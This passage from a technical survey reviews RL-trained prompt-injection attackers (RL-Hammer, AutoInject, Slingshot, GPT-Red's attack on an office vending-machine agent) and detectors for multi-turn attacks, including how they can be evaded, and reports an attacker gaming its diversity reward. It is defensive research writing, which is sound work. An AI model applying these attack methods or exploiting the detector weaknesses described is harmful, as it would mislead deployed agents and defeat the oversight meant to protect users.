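Outsiders usually have less information to learn from. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker called RL-Hammer using only feedback on whether each attack worked. The attacker model receives a goal, such as unlocking the user's front door, and writes one passage of text, which the simulator puts in a tool's output. The reward depends on whether the target then calls the right tool with the right details.

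An attacker trained with ordinary GRPO succeeded about 60% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B but almost never against models defended against injection. Training first on an easy target and then on a harder one also failed, because the attacker had learned tricks that worked only on the easy target.

Wen and colleagues instead tested every attack on both an easy target and a resistant one throughout training, and gave partial credit for fooling only one. Suppose four attacks fail against the resistant target, but one of them works on the easy target. Their rewards then differ, which gives GRPO a training signal. Some of the strategies the attacker develops this way also work on the resistant target, and from then on it can learn from both targets.

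The main tests used InjecAgent, a simpler simulator than AgentDojo. Its agent has only two tools, one for the user's task and one that the attacker wants it to use. The injection always arrives with the first tool result, as Rashidi notes. These are the results on 100 test cases, with an attacker trained against each target:

| Target | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 98% |
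| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 72% |

Wen and colleagues claim a success rate of at least 80% on every target, but their own results for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 are lower.

The attacks carried over to other models unevenly. The attacker trained against GPT-4o succeeded 56% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 1% of the time against GPT-5 and never against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

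On AgentDojo, where the agent has every tool in the environment, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates are closer to the maximum than they look, because the same agents completed only 63% and 40% of the attacker's tasks when the researchers presented the tasks as ordinary user requests. Part of the drop from InjecAgent therefore comes from tasks the agents couldn't or wouldn't do for anyone.

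### How RL-Hammer cheated on its diversity reward

RL-Hammer's attacker tends to settle on one pattern and use it for every goal. In one training run, it learned to put the same kind of polite text around the attacker's instruction without changing the instruction. A developer who wants to find many different weaknesses needs more varied attacks.

Researchers had already tried to get it through the reward. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), earlier work from OpenAI, had applied reinforcement learning to indirect injection with variety as one of its aims. Wen and colleagues tested several measures of similarity and gave their attacker an extra reward for low scores. BLEU measures overlap in wording. Embedding similarity compares meaning, using numbers that another model assigns to each text. They also asked a language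 model to judge how alike the attacks were. In this table, lower scores mean more variety:

| Extra reward based on | BLEU | Embedding similarity | Language-model judge | Attack success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Embedding similarity | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Language-model judge | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |

The attacker scored much better on whichever measure it trained on and succeeded almost as often. But when the researchers read the attacks, they found mostly superficial changes. The attacker trained on BLEU had varied its capitalization and swapped words, and the one trained on embedding similarity had put irrelevant trivia questions in front of the same basic attack.

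This is partly visible in the scores. Training on BLEU made the attacks slightly more similar in meaning, and training on the judge barely changed that similarity. The judge also gave a nearly perfect score to the attacks with the trivia questions, so agreement between two measures doesn't prove that the variety is real.

Training an attacker against more targets may work better than measuring the variety of its attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against one defender often collapsed into a narrow class of attacks. In another experiment, they trained an attacker against nine defenders with different vulnerabilities. An attack that worked on one defender often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned different strategies for different targets, not just superficial variations such as extra capital letters.

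### AutoInject: learning from failed attempts

AutoInject, the program in *Learning to Inject*, trains a separate attacker for each combination of user task and injection task, with at most 260 runs of the target agent. The attacker writes a suffix to add after a standard injected instruction.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a Markov decision process in which each action is the choice of the next token in the suffix. The target doesn't respond until the suffix is complete, so the process isn't a conversation.

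Because rewards are rare, another language model compares each new suffix with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is better. If four suffixes all fail but get estimates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, GRPO can still learn from the differences. These estimates are guesses, so their weight in the reward changes during training to keep them from outweighing real successes.

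The reward can also include a score for completing the user's task. A developer can measure this when testing its own agent, but an outside attacker usually can't.

On AgentDojo, AutoInject succeeded 58.0% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5% against GPT-5-nano. The best handwritten attacks succeeded 23.6% and 1.6% of the time. The comparison favours AutoInject because it can make up to 260 attempts at each case, while a handwritten attack is one fixed text.

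The researchers' tests of AutoInject without some of its parts are more informative. These are the success rates in the banking environment:

| Version of AutoInject | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---:|---:|
| Complete | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Without comparisons | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Without GRPO | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Without either | 90.5% | 17.4% |

The version without either part generates many suffixes and keeps the best. It did almost as well as the complete program against GPT-4.1-nano, but the complete program succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5-nano. Learning from earlier tries is more valuable when the target is stronger and successes are rare.

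Agents sometimes completed more user tasks under attack than without one. GPT-5-nano completed 90.2% of user tasks with AutoInject's suffixes and 80.4% with no attack. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reward for completing the user's task. Selection probably contributes too, because the program can keep the best of many runs. A user who checks only whether the task was completed would miss many of these attacks.

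AutoInject also succeeded 21.9% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection, while no handwritten attack exceeded 3.1%. These rates are consistent with seven and one successes out of 32, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

Chen and colleagues trained AutoInject and RL-Hammer against GPT-5-nano, then reused the attacks on new tasks and other models. AutoInject did better against four of the five targets, including GPT-4o-mini, where it succeeded 48.3% of the time, compared with 25.0% for RL-Hammer. RL-Hammer did better against GPT-5-nano itself, with 25.0% to AutoInject's 10.0%. The test had only eight combinations of tasks, and RL-Hammer's successes against GPT-5-nano were all on the two that involved banking, the only kind of task it had trained on. This suggests that RL-Hammer learned attacks that work mainly on tasks like those in its training set,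 but a broader training set might have changed that.

### Slingshot: talking to the agent

In *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026), Slingshot's attacker converses with an agent instead of planting text. The attacker has no tools and tries to talk the agent into misusing its own, for example to reveal a customer's passport number. It can send up to three messages during training, and it sees the agent's replies and shortened versions of the tool results. Nellessen and Kachman adapted AgentDojo for this purpose and removed all planted text.

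They call the attack a jailbreak and distinguish it from indirect injection. It also resembles direct prompt injection, because in half of the training conversations the developer instructs the agent to protect company data, and the attacker has to get around those instructions.

The reward combines a check for the forbidden tool calls with a judge's score for how coherent the attack was. It falls if the agent refuses, if the agent ends the conversation, or if the attacker writes gibberish. Before these penalties, a failed attack with a perfect score from the judge gets the same reward as a successful one with a score of zero. The judge's score can therefore influence what the attacker learns, but it can't inflate the final success rate, which depends only on the agent's actions.

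Slingshot succeeded 67.0% of the time against Qwen2.5-32B on 41 tasks that it hadn't trained on, compared with 1.7% for the same attacker model before training. The researchers had chosen tasks on which an untrained attacker succeeded in no more than 6% of attempts, so the starting rate was bound to be low. They also required most of the failures to involve a refusal, which excluded tasks that the agent was unable to do.

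Longer conversations helped Slingshot only a little. It learned to send short messages that read like commands rather than build trust or persuade. In a comparison during training, attackers limited to one message reached a peak success rate of 73.1%, and attackers allowed up to three reached 77.4%. The 67.0% result comes from a test with a single message.

Conversation may still be useful against agents despite this result. Three short messages leave little room for a gradual approach, and training doesn't reward an attacker for learning one if the first message already succeeds.

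Slingshot's success rate against other models ranged from 0% for Claude 3 Haiku to 57.8% for DeepSeek V3.1. It reached 56.0% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but an untrained attacker with no instructions to deceive reached 40.7%, because Gemini did many of these tasks when simply asked.

### One turn for the attacker, many for the target

An attack on an agent can be multi-turn for the target even if the attacker acts only once:

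| Program | What the attacker supplies | Attacker's turns in the final attack | Target's turns | Feedback during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas attacker | Planted content, such as an email | One in OpenAI's example | Up to hundreds | The agent's reasoning and actions |
| RL-Hammer | A passage in a tool's output | One | One on InjecAgent, several on AgentDojo | Whether the attack worked |
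| AutoInject | A suffix to an injected instruction | One | Several | Whether the attack worked, comparisons, and sometimes the user's task |
| Slingshot | Messages to the agent | Up to three in training, one in the main test | Several | The agent's replies, whether the attack worked, and a judge's score |

The Atlas attacker's rehearsals and AutoInject's many attempts are part of the search, so they never reach the agent under attack. A detector watching the agent would find one hostile passage followed by a series of actions. It would have no suspicious conversation to analyse, except perhaps with Slingshot.

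RL-Hammer, AutoInject and Slingshot therefore provide little evidence about attackers who split an injection into fragments across several documents, as Lee and colleagues did. GPT-Red can hold conversations with its target in some settings, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it was trained less on multi-turn attacks.

### How far simulated attacks apply to real systems

A simulator can make attacks look too easy. AgentDojo specifies which tools the agent should call for each task, so it can put the injection where the agent will read it. A real attacker can't be sure the agent will read the injection, as Rashidi's experiment showed. Finished products may also have defences that the simulator lacks. Wallace and colleagues say that, for this reason, some of their own tests overstate the success of real attackers.

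A simulator can also count an attack as a failure when the real outcome would depend on the user. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 kept asking for clarification before acting. The test didn't work because AgentDojo expects agents to act immediately and has no user to answer questions. A real user might spot the attack when asked, or might approve the action without reading it.

The range of tasks also matters, because a defence that ignored every instruction in a tool's output would look good in a simulator with no helpful third-party instructions but would be a nuisance in practice. A software agent, for example, may need to follow the installation steps in a project's documentation. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses, has longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful.

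Simulators also differ in where the attacker can plant text. *LivePI* (2026) includes email, group chats, local files, web pages and code repositories. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests 13 models on AgentDojo to see whether comparisons between them hold when the injection arrives by a different route. If the comparisons don't hold, a model that looks safest against malicious emails may not be safest against malicious web pages.

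The most direct evidence that a rehearsed attack can work outside a simulator comes from a vending machine in OpenAI's office. An AI agent runs the machine, setting prices, ordering stock and talking to customers on Slack. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The company reported the flaws, and new safeguards were in testing by July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026).

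This was one small system, and OpenAI supplied the simulation. An outsider would have to build a simulation or train the attacker on a different model, in which case the attack might not transfer. RL-Hammer's attacks transferred to some models but not others.

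## How can a detector judge a whole conversation?

A detector for multi-turn attacks has to combine evidence from many messages into one decision before the attack succeeds. Developers have tried simple formulas, trained classifiers, hand-written rules and measurements of a model's internal activity. They built most of these detectors to catch jailbreaks, so there is less evidence on how well they detect prompt injection.

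### Four ways to combine evidence

A detector can:

- score each turn separately and use the highest score,
- add up the scores as the conversation continues,
- read the full text of the conversation, or
- keep a summary of the conversation and update it after every turn.

The code-word case shows how using the highest score differs from adding scores up. Suppose a classifier gives each message a risk score from 0 to 1. One detector raises an alarm if any message scores at least 0.7. Another keeps a running total that never falls below zero. For each message, it adds the score minus 0.2, where 0.2 is the average score of harmless messages. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 1.

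One attacker asks five mildly suspicious questions about the bird. Another makes two harmless remarks, demands the code word outright, and then goes back to small talk.

| Turn | Gradual questions: score | Gradual questions: running total | Outright demand: score | Outright demand: running total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
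| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The highest-score detector catches only the outright demand, on turn 3, and the running total catches only the gradual questions, on turn 5. The running total would also raise a false alarm about a birdwatcher who asked the same five questions.

This kind of running total is called CUSUM, for cumulative sum, and engineers have long used it to detect changes in a stream of measurements. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to jailbreaks, but first converts each score to log-odds. A score of 0.4 then counts as −0.4, 0.9 as 2.2 and 0.999 as 6.9, so a single blatant message can set off the alarm.

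Adding up scores across turns helps only if the individual turns look fairly harmless. *HRGuard* (2026), a filter for relationship manipulation, can act on the score of one turn, a cumulative score or certain definite warning signs. In its evaluation, the turn score and the cumulative score triggered the filter almost equally often, because the attackers' individual turns scored well above the threshold.

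Reading the full text can reveal a connection between messages that all score zero. If the classifier gives every question about the bird a zero, adding up the scores won't help, but a model that reads all the questions may or may not notice that together they identify the secret. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* tested Llama 3.3 70B by having it examine each full conversation for the user's intent, the potential harm and known jailbreak tactics. The model caught only 47.1% of the jailbreaks, even though a positive verdict on any of the three was enough to flag a conversation.

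Using a summary of the conversation keeps the computation for each turn roughly constant. Yan and colleagues use 69 numbers to describe the conversation at each turn, while *TRACE* (2026), which is unrelated to the attack program of the same name, uses a written description. However, the summary may leave out something that matters later. For example, "the user is asking about birds" omits which facts about the code word the assistant has already given away.

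### When to raise the alarm

Detection is a sequential decision. On each turn, the detector can pass the conversation as harmless, flag it, or wait for more evidence. Waiting gives it more evidence, but an attack may succeed in the meantime.

A detector can decide whether to flag a conversation or wait another turn by comparing the expected penalties. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 50 for a leaked code word, and the detector estimates a 10% chance of an attack. Flagging has an expected penalty of 0.9, because there is a 90% chance that the user is innocent. If an attack would have a 5% chance of succeeding on the next turn, waiting has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.05 × 50 = 0.25, so the detector should wait. If the chance of success rises to 30%, the expected penalty for waiting is 1.5, and the detector should flag the conversation even though the estimated chance of an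 attack is still 10%.

A detector can also have an action between passing and flagging. *TRACE* has a "caution" action, which it used on the second turn of an XTeaming attack, when the user moved from cybersecurity in general to how malware avoids detection. The shift was suspicious, but the assistant could still answer helpfully without giving operational instructions.

Every turn is another chance for a false alarm. If errors are independent, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns will raise a false alarm in about 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations. To keep that figure at 1%, it could wrongly flag only about 0.05% of turns. Real errors tend to cluster, because someone writing a crime novel may cause several false alarms in one conversation and someone asking about recipes may cause none. With a 1% rate per turn, the share of conversations wrongly flagged would then be somewhere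 between 1% and 18%.

How early a detector can raise a justified alarm depends on when the evidence appears. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes three points in a harmful agent run:

- The evidence onset is when the agent first commits to anything harmful.
- The goal onset is when it first commits to the attacker's actual goal.
- The execution onset is the first tool call at or after the goal onset, or the goal onset itself if no tool call follows.

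Suppose the sandboxed assistant reads a planted file that tells it to email the code word to a stranger. If the assistant writes that it will do so, that message is both the evidence onset and the goal onset. The call to the email tool is the execution onset. A detector that watches the assistant's behaviour should raise the alarm between the message and the call. It could flag the file earlier, but the assistant might have ignored the instruction.

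Yan and colleagues use detection lead to measure how early a detector raises an alarm. If the detector raises an alarm on turn t and the target first gives a harmful reply on turn c, the lead is c − t. Their detector, SafeDream, checks each message before the target replies, so an alarm with a lead of zero still comes in time to stop the harmful reply.

SafeDream reads the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. A small network turns these into risk scores that go into the running total. If the total is close to the threshold, SafeDream simulates eight three-turn continuations with messages from known attacks and eight with harmless messages. A large gap between the two sets of results means the target would be vulnerable if an attack continued, so SafeDream raises the alarm early.

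On three sets of jailbreaks, SafeDream had an average lead of 1.06 to 1.20 turns. Five classifiers that judged each turn separately had average leads between −0.89 and −0.07, so their alarms tended to come after the harmful reply. The best competitor, TARS, which retrains the target instead of adding a detector, had leads of 0.31 to 0.55.

SafeDream's earlier warnings came with more false alarms. It wrongly flagged 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations, compared with 4.2% to 5.9% for TARS. A detector that flagged every conversation on the first turn would have the longest possible lead, so the lead means little without the false-positive rate.

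### Peak + Accumulation

Corll's detector runs in a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the model and inspects every request. It searches user messages and tool outputs for phrases in several categories, such as false claims of authority. Each category has a weight, and a message's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, capped at 1. The detector doesn't use a language model because one would add cost and a delay of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and would itself be vulnerable to prompt injection.

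An obvious way to combine these scores is to average them, perhaps with more weight on later messages. But if every message scores 0.5, the average is 0.5, however long the attack lasts, and it can never reach a threshold of 0.7. Corll's formula starts from the highest score instead:

score = peak + 0.45 × match ratio + diversity + bonuses

The match ratio is the share of messages with a score above zero. Diversity adds 0.15 for every category after the first. The program adds 0.2 if the scores rise over at least three consecutive turns, and 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message. It caps the total at 1 and blocks the request if the total reaches 0.7.

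Corll gives three examples with four messages each. The averages in this table give the last message twice the weight of the first:

| Message scores | Categories matched | Weighted average | Peak + Accumulation | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.41 | Allow |
| 0, 0.3, 0, 0.5 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.88 | Block |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | Block |

The formula shares part of an average's weakness because it depends on the proportion of messages that match, not their number. Twenty matching messages out of twenty score no higher than one out of one. Harmless messages also lower the score. If three of four messages score 0.3, the total is about 0.64, and the program allows the request. Most of the attacks Corll's detector missed were of this kind, with a single low-weight category and some messages that matched nothing.

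One suspicious message among several harmless ones doesn't trigger the formula. Corll included 60 such conversations in the test and labelled them harmless, although each contained an injection sentence. A proxy using this formula would therefore need another filter for single-message attacks. The formula would also miss the gradual questions about the code word, since they contain none of the phrases it detects.

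The test results depend heavily on how Corll built the attacks. When Corll raised the weight on the match ratio from 0.375 to 0.4, recall rose from 77.4% to 89.8%, while the false-positive rate rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. This happened because a group of attacks matched one category of weight 0.3 in every message, so the new weight brought all their scores to 0.7. Real attacks would be less uniform. Corll says the data for choosing the weight were separate from the final test data, but the chart of this experiment lists the same 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations as the final test. The reported recall of 90.8% and false-positive rate of 1.20% may therefore be too favourable.

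### The hierarchical attention detector

This detector's developers, who work for the security vendor Zscaler, wanted a classifier that could connect distant turns without the computation needed to process the whole conversation as one text. Attention, the operation that lets a language model relate each token to the others, requires computation that grows with the square of the text's length. For 24 turns of 256 tokens each, attention over the full text requires about 37.7 million comparisons per layer. Processing each turn separately requires only about 1.6 million.

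The detector works in three steps:

1. An encoder with 278 million parameters reads each turn separately. It produces one vector (a list of numbers) that summarizes the turn and another vector for each token.
2. A smaller network with four layers reads the turn summaries in order, with labels for the speaker and position. Self-attention compares the summaries with each other, so the network can learn patterns such as escalation. Cross-attention lets it look up individual tokens in any turn.
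3. The network combines the results into one vector for the conversation, giving more weight to turns it has learned to treat as important, and converts this into a probability of a jailbreak.

The developers trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks. It had an F1 of 0.9394, with 92.1% recall, 95.9% precision and a false-positive rate of 2.8%. Claude Opus 4.7, the best general model they tried, had 78.3% recall and a false-positive rate of 5.8%. They report its F1 as 0.869, but the precision and recall they give for it imply 0.840, so their detector's lead is larger than they claim.

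To find out which parts mattered, they removed them in turn:

| Version | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Complete detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Self-attention only | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Cross-attention only | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Average of the turn summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |

Comparing turns accounts for most of the improvement in recall over a simple average. Looking up individual words then nearly halves the false alarms. Some harmless conversations, such as a series of increasingly difficult programming questions, have the same overall shape as an escalating attack, but the detector can tell them apart by their exact words.

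The comparison with Claude gives the trained detector an advantage, because the harmless conversations in its training and test sets came from the same four chat collections. The developers removed duplicates, but the detector had still been trained on many conversations of the same type as those in the test set, and Claude had not.

The 2.8% false-positive rate also comes from judging each complete conversation once. Running the detector after every turn to stop attacks early would create more chances for a false alarm. The developers describe this use but didn't test it.

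Nearly all the attacks were jailbreaks, and a small group were prompt injections. The detector keeps only the last 24 turns and at most 256 tokens of each, or roughly 190 English words. The token limit could be a serious problem for detecting indirect injection, because a web page or email is often longer and the planted instruction might be in the part that the detector discards.

### SpecGuard's rules about the order of events

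A trained classifier gives a probability but doesn't show which events caused it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead wrote explicit rules in *SpecGuard* about which events must not happen in a conversation, and in what order. They describe each turn with 15 true-or-false statements, such as that the user has a harmful objective, that the user asks the assistant to continue, or that the reply contains procedural detail. Fifty-two hand-written text matchers provide the evidence for these statements in English and Chinese.

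The rules use linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. One of them has this form:

F(harmful objective AND X(request to continue AND substantive help))

F means "at some turn" and X means "on the next turn". The rule matches if the user states a harmful objective on one turn, then asks the assistant to continue on the next and receives real help. Four of the ten rules concern a single turn and the other six two consecutive turns. Some statements refer to an objective from much earlier, so the rules can cover longer attacks.

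Software checks each rule with a small machine that has two or three states. In the code-word case, the machine for a rule like the one above would work as follows:

| Event | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| The conversation begins | Searching |
| The user says they want to find out the code word | Objective found |
| The user changes the subject | Searching |
| The user again says they want the code word | Objective found |
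| The user asks for more, and the assistant's draft reply contains a revealing clue | Violation |

SpecGuard checks each reply before the user sees it, so in this example the user never receives the clue. This requires control over when the application releases a reply, and it means the user can't watch the reply appear word by word. SpecGuard doesn't need access to the target's internals. Its alarm identifies the rule, the turns and the text that triggered it, so a person can check why it blocked the reply.

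Each SpecGuard rule triggers an alarm only if the assistant gives substantive help, so a harmful request alone can't trigger one. This prevents some false positives, but SpecGuard won't flag an attacker who tries ten approaches and gets no help. A developer who wants to find and block persistent attackers would need another method.

Li and colleagues tested SpecGuard on three sets of jailbreak conversations. It caught 98.4% of the attacks in the Chinese set, with a false-positive rate of 2.8%, and 96.9% in the English version, with a false-positive rate of 10.7%. On SafeMTData, where Corll's phrase search caught nothing, SpecGuard caught 90.7%, with a false-positive rate of 3.6%. Both methods use text patterns, but SpecGuard looks for harmful subjects and for help in the assistant's replies, as well as phrases typical of injection.

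SpecGuard did much better than four existing classifiers that judged each turn separately, but most of its advantage didn't come from the order of events:

| Test set | Best single-turn classifier: F1 | SpecGuard's same-turn rules: F1 | All SpecGuard rules: F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 0.759 | 0.975 | 0.981 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 0.652 | 0.899 | 0.942 |
| SafeMTData | 0.717 | 0.877 | 0.939 |

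The cross-turn rules did find attacks that the others missed. In the English set, they added 172 correct detections and only 14 false alarms.

Li and colleagues prove that their software applies the rules correctly, but the proof assumes that the 15 statements are correct. If an attacker rephrases a request so that the text matchers miss it, the rules get no input from that request.

SpecGuard averaged 13.8 milliseconds per turn on an Apple M4 processor. Four processes shared the work, so each turn used about 55 milliseconds of one process's time, which is still fast compared with a call to a large model.

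### TurnGate and the earliest harmful turn

*One Turn Too Late* (2026) introduced TurnGate, which looks for the turn on which the attacker would first gain a harmful capability. Li and colleagues call this moment "harmful capability closure". *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes TurnGate as a trained monitor that reads the conversation so far together with the target's pending reply, and blocks the earliest reply that would make harm possible.

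Suppose the attacker in the code-word case has narrowed the possibilities to a heron and an egret, and now asks about the bird's colour. An answer of "grey" would leave only the heron. A monitor that reads only the question can't determine whether the assistant will answer or refuse, but one that also reads the draft reply can block the answer and let a refusal through.

This approach could avoid many early false alarms, because a birdwatcher can ask several questions before the monitor needs to act. But the monitor has to recognize the last piece of information an attacker needs. It will act too late if it overestimates how much the attacker still has to learn, which may happen when the attacker already knows something that isn't in the conversation.

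### Changes in an agent's internal representations

An agent's hidden states may also change in a recognizable way during an attack. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* presents a detector called DART that measures these changes. DART needs access to the hidden states, so someone who uses a proprietary model through an ordinary API can't run it.

DART records the hidden state at one layer of the model before and after the agent receives each user message or tool result. The change is

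δᵢ = hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ

where hᵢ is the state before item i, and the first item is number 0. The researchers calculate the average change in harmful runs and subtract the average change in harmless ones. This gives a direction, u, that points from harmless behaviour towards harmful behaviour. DART measures how far each change goes in this direction and adds up the results:

Aₜ = δ₀·u + δ₁·u + … + δₜ·u = (hₜ₊₁ − h₀)·u

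The intermediate states cancel out, so the total depends only on the agent's starting and current states. DART raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. It can also identify the item that contributed most, which may be the planted text.

Harmless work also moves the hidden state. If each harmless tool result adds a small change, the sum over a long run can grow large enough to hide the effect of one planted instruction. The researchers therefore remove the average harmless change from u, along with the main ways in which harmless changes vary, a step they call denoising.

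They tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on two kinds of attack. ASEval, the injection test, plants instructions in otherwise harmless agent runs, on average in 1.8 of 6.7 messages or tool results. Denoising raised the share of attacks caught from 7–40%, depending on the model, to 60–85%. The denoised detector raised no false alarms, but the percentages are consistent with about 40 harmless runs per model, and a detector with a true false-alarm rate of a few per cent could easily raise none in 40 runs.

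Some successful detections were also partly luck. In 13% to 16% of the attacked runs that DART flagged, the total had passed the threshold before the agent reached the first planted instruction.

In the other test, MT-AgentRisk, the user divides a harmful task into steps that each look acceptable. This is closer to a jailbreak than to indirect injection. DART caught every attack, and its false-positive rate ranged from 0% to 28%, with an average of 12%.

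When DART detects an attack, it adds a warning to the agent's context and lets the agent continue, so the attack can still succeed. DART flagged every attack on MT-AgentRisk, and its warnings reduced attack success from 84% to 25%. On ASEval, success fell from 97% to 52%. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent's final response was not a refusal, so these figures may include runs without any harmful action.

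DART added 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step. A method that used another language model to simulate possible next actions added about 6.7 seconds on the same computer. The researchers suggest using DART to decide when to run the slower method.

### Reviewing each action before it runs

An agent can read an injection without doing any harm, so another option is to check its actions. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) places a reviewer immediately before any action that would affect another system, make a lasting change or deliver a result. The reviewer reads the agent's instructions, its recorded messages, tool calls and tool results, and the pending action. It allows or blocks that action.

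In one of their examples, an agent processes refunds. It correctly issues two and notes that a third customer has already received one. But the attacker has added text to a tool's response, claiming that the third refund never arrived. The agent checks the order, amount and recipient, finds that they all match genuine records, and refunds $3,612.59 a second time. The injection contains accurate data, and the action looks like part of the agent's job.

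The reviewer can't simply block every action that depends on outside text, because the agent needs such text to work. Liu and colleagues' method, Path-Aligned Attribution (PAA), instead asks what role the text played:

1. It lists the sources the agent has read and what the user asked for.
2. It divides the pending action into parts, such as the recipient and the amount, and finds the source of each part and the reason for choosing it.
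3. If an attacker could have written one of those sources, a language model judges whether the user's task justified relying on it in that way. PAA blocks the action if the source improperly influenced the decision or conflicts with other evidence, and the effect is significant.

In the refund example, copying an amount from the tool's response would be normal, but treating the response as a reason to issue another refund would not. Software checks that every passage the model cites exists, but it can't check whether the model interpreted the passage correctly.

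Liu and colleagues tested PAA on 479 successful indirect injections against two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each paired with a harmless run of the same task. These runs contained 3,112 actions to review, of which 1,140 advanced an attack. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the reviewer, the results were as follows:

| Method and agent | Harmful actions blocked | Other actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
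| PAA, Claude Code | 86.1% | 6.0% |
| PAA, Codex | 86.0% | 7.7% |
| ARGUS, Claude Code | 44.1% | 32.5% |
| ARGUS, Codex | 47.3% | 15.8% |

ARGUS, an earlier reviewer that checks whether trusted sources support an action, was PAA's strongest competitor. PAA's advantage was less consistent when GPT-5.5 did the reviewing.

The share of harmless tasks interrupted can be much higher than the share of actions wrongly blocked, because an agent takes several actions in one task. Harmless runs contained an average of 2.6 reviewed actions for Claude Code and 3.7 for Codex. If errors are independent and equally common in harmless and attacked runs, PAA would interrupt about 15% of harmless Claude Code runs and 25% of harmless Codex runs.

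Liu and colleagues applied PAA to recorded runs, so the results don't show what the agents would have done after being blocked. They might have asked the user, found another way to complete the harmful action, or abandoned the task. The researchers also assumed that the attacker couldn't influence the reviewer, even though the reviewer reads the same planted text as the agent.

### How the detectors compare

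The detectors need different access and make their decisions at different times:

| Detector | Input | When it decides | Processing cost | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak + Accumulation | User messages and tool outputs | Before the target receives a request | Phrase search, no model | Artificial injection conversations made from jailbreak prompts |
| Hierarchical attention | Up to 24 turns, without the last reply | After the last user message | A 278-million-parameter encoder and a smaller network | Jailbreaks, with a few injections |
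| SafeDream | Hidden states | Before each reply | A small network; simulation adds under 0.1 seconds | Jailbreaks |
| SpecGuard | Messages and draft replies | Before releasing each reply | About 14 milliseconds per turn with four processes | Jailbreaks |
| TurnGate | Earlier messages and the draft reply | Before releasing each reply | A trained monitor | Harmful intent hidden in conversations |
| DART | The agent's hidden states | Before the next action | 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step | Indirect injection and divided harmful tasks |
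| PAA | The agent's record and pending action | Before each consequential action | Up to three stages that use a large model | Indirect injection |

Ranking these detectors by their error rates would be misleading. PAA's 6% is a share of actions, while SpecGuard's 2.8% is a share of conversations, and the attacks were different. Even on the same test set, papers can differ in what they count as a positive. In SafeMTData, Li and colleagues counted every complete attack, including those that ended in a refusal, while Yan and colleagues were trying to predict whether the target would comply.

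Anyone using a model through an ordinary API can run the text-based detectors, but SafeDream and DART need access to a model's hidden states. DART and PAA have the most relevant tests for indirect injection. They could also complement each other, since DART needs little enough compute to run on every step and PAA could examine only the actions that matter.

All these detectors judge a single conversation or agent run, so an attacker can escape the accumulated evidence by starting a new one. *Magnet* (2026) addresses this by tracking what a user has obtained across sessions. It counts capabilities, such as working pieces of code, instead of inferring intent, because an attacker can easily give each request an innocent explanation.

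## How do simulated attacks become training data for a defender?

Detectors and resistant agents both learn from examples, and a trained attacker can produce as many as its developer can afford to run. Before a recorded conversation can be used for training, someone has to check what happened in it, label it, and find harmless conversations to compare it with. Most researchers who do this train the agent itself to resist injection, so their work usually provides only indirect evidence about how to train a separate detector.

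### From conversations to training examples

In the code-word case, someone building a detector could work through seven steps:

1. Generate conversations. The attacker model tries many times to get the code word, and the simulator records every message, tool call and result.
2. Verify the outcomes. A judge or a piece of software checks whether the assistant revealed "heron".
3. Label the conversations as attacks or harmless, and perhaps mark the turn where each attack begins.
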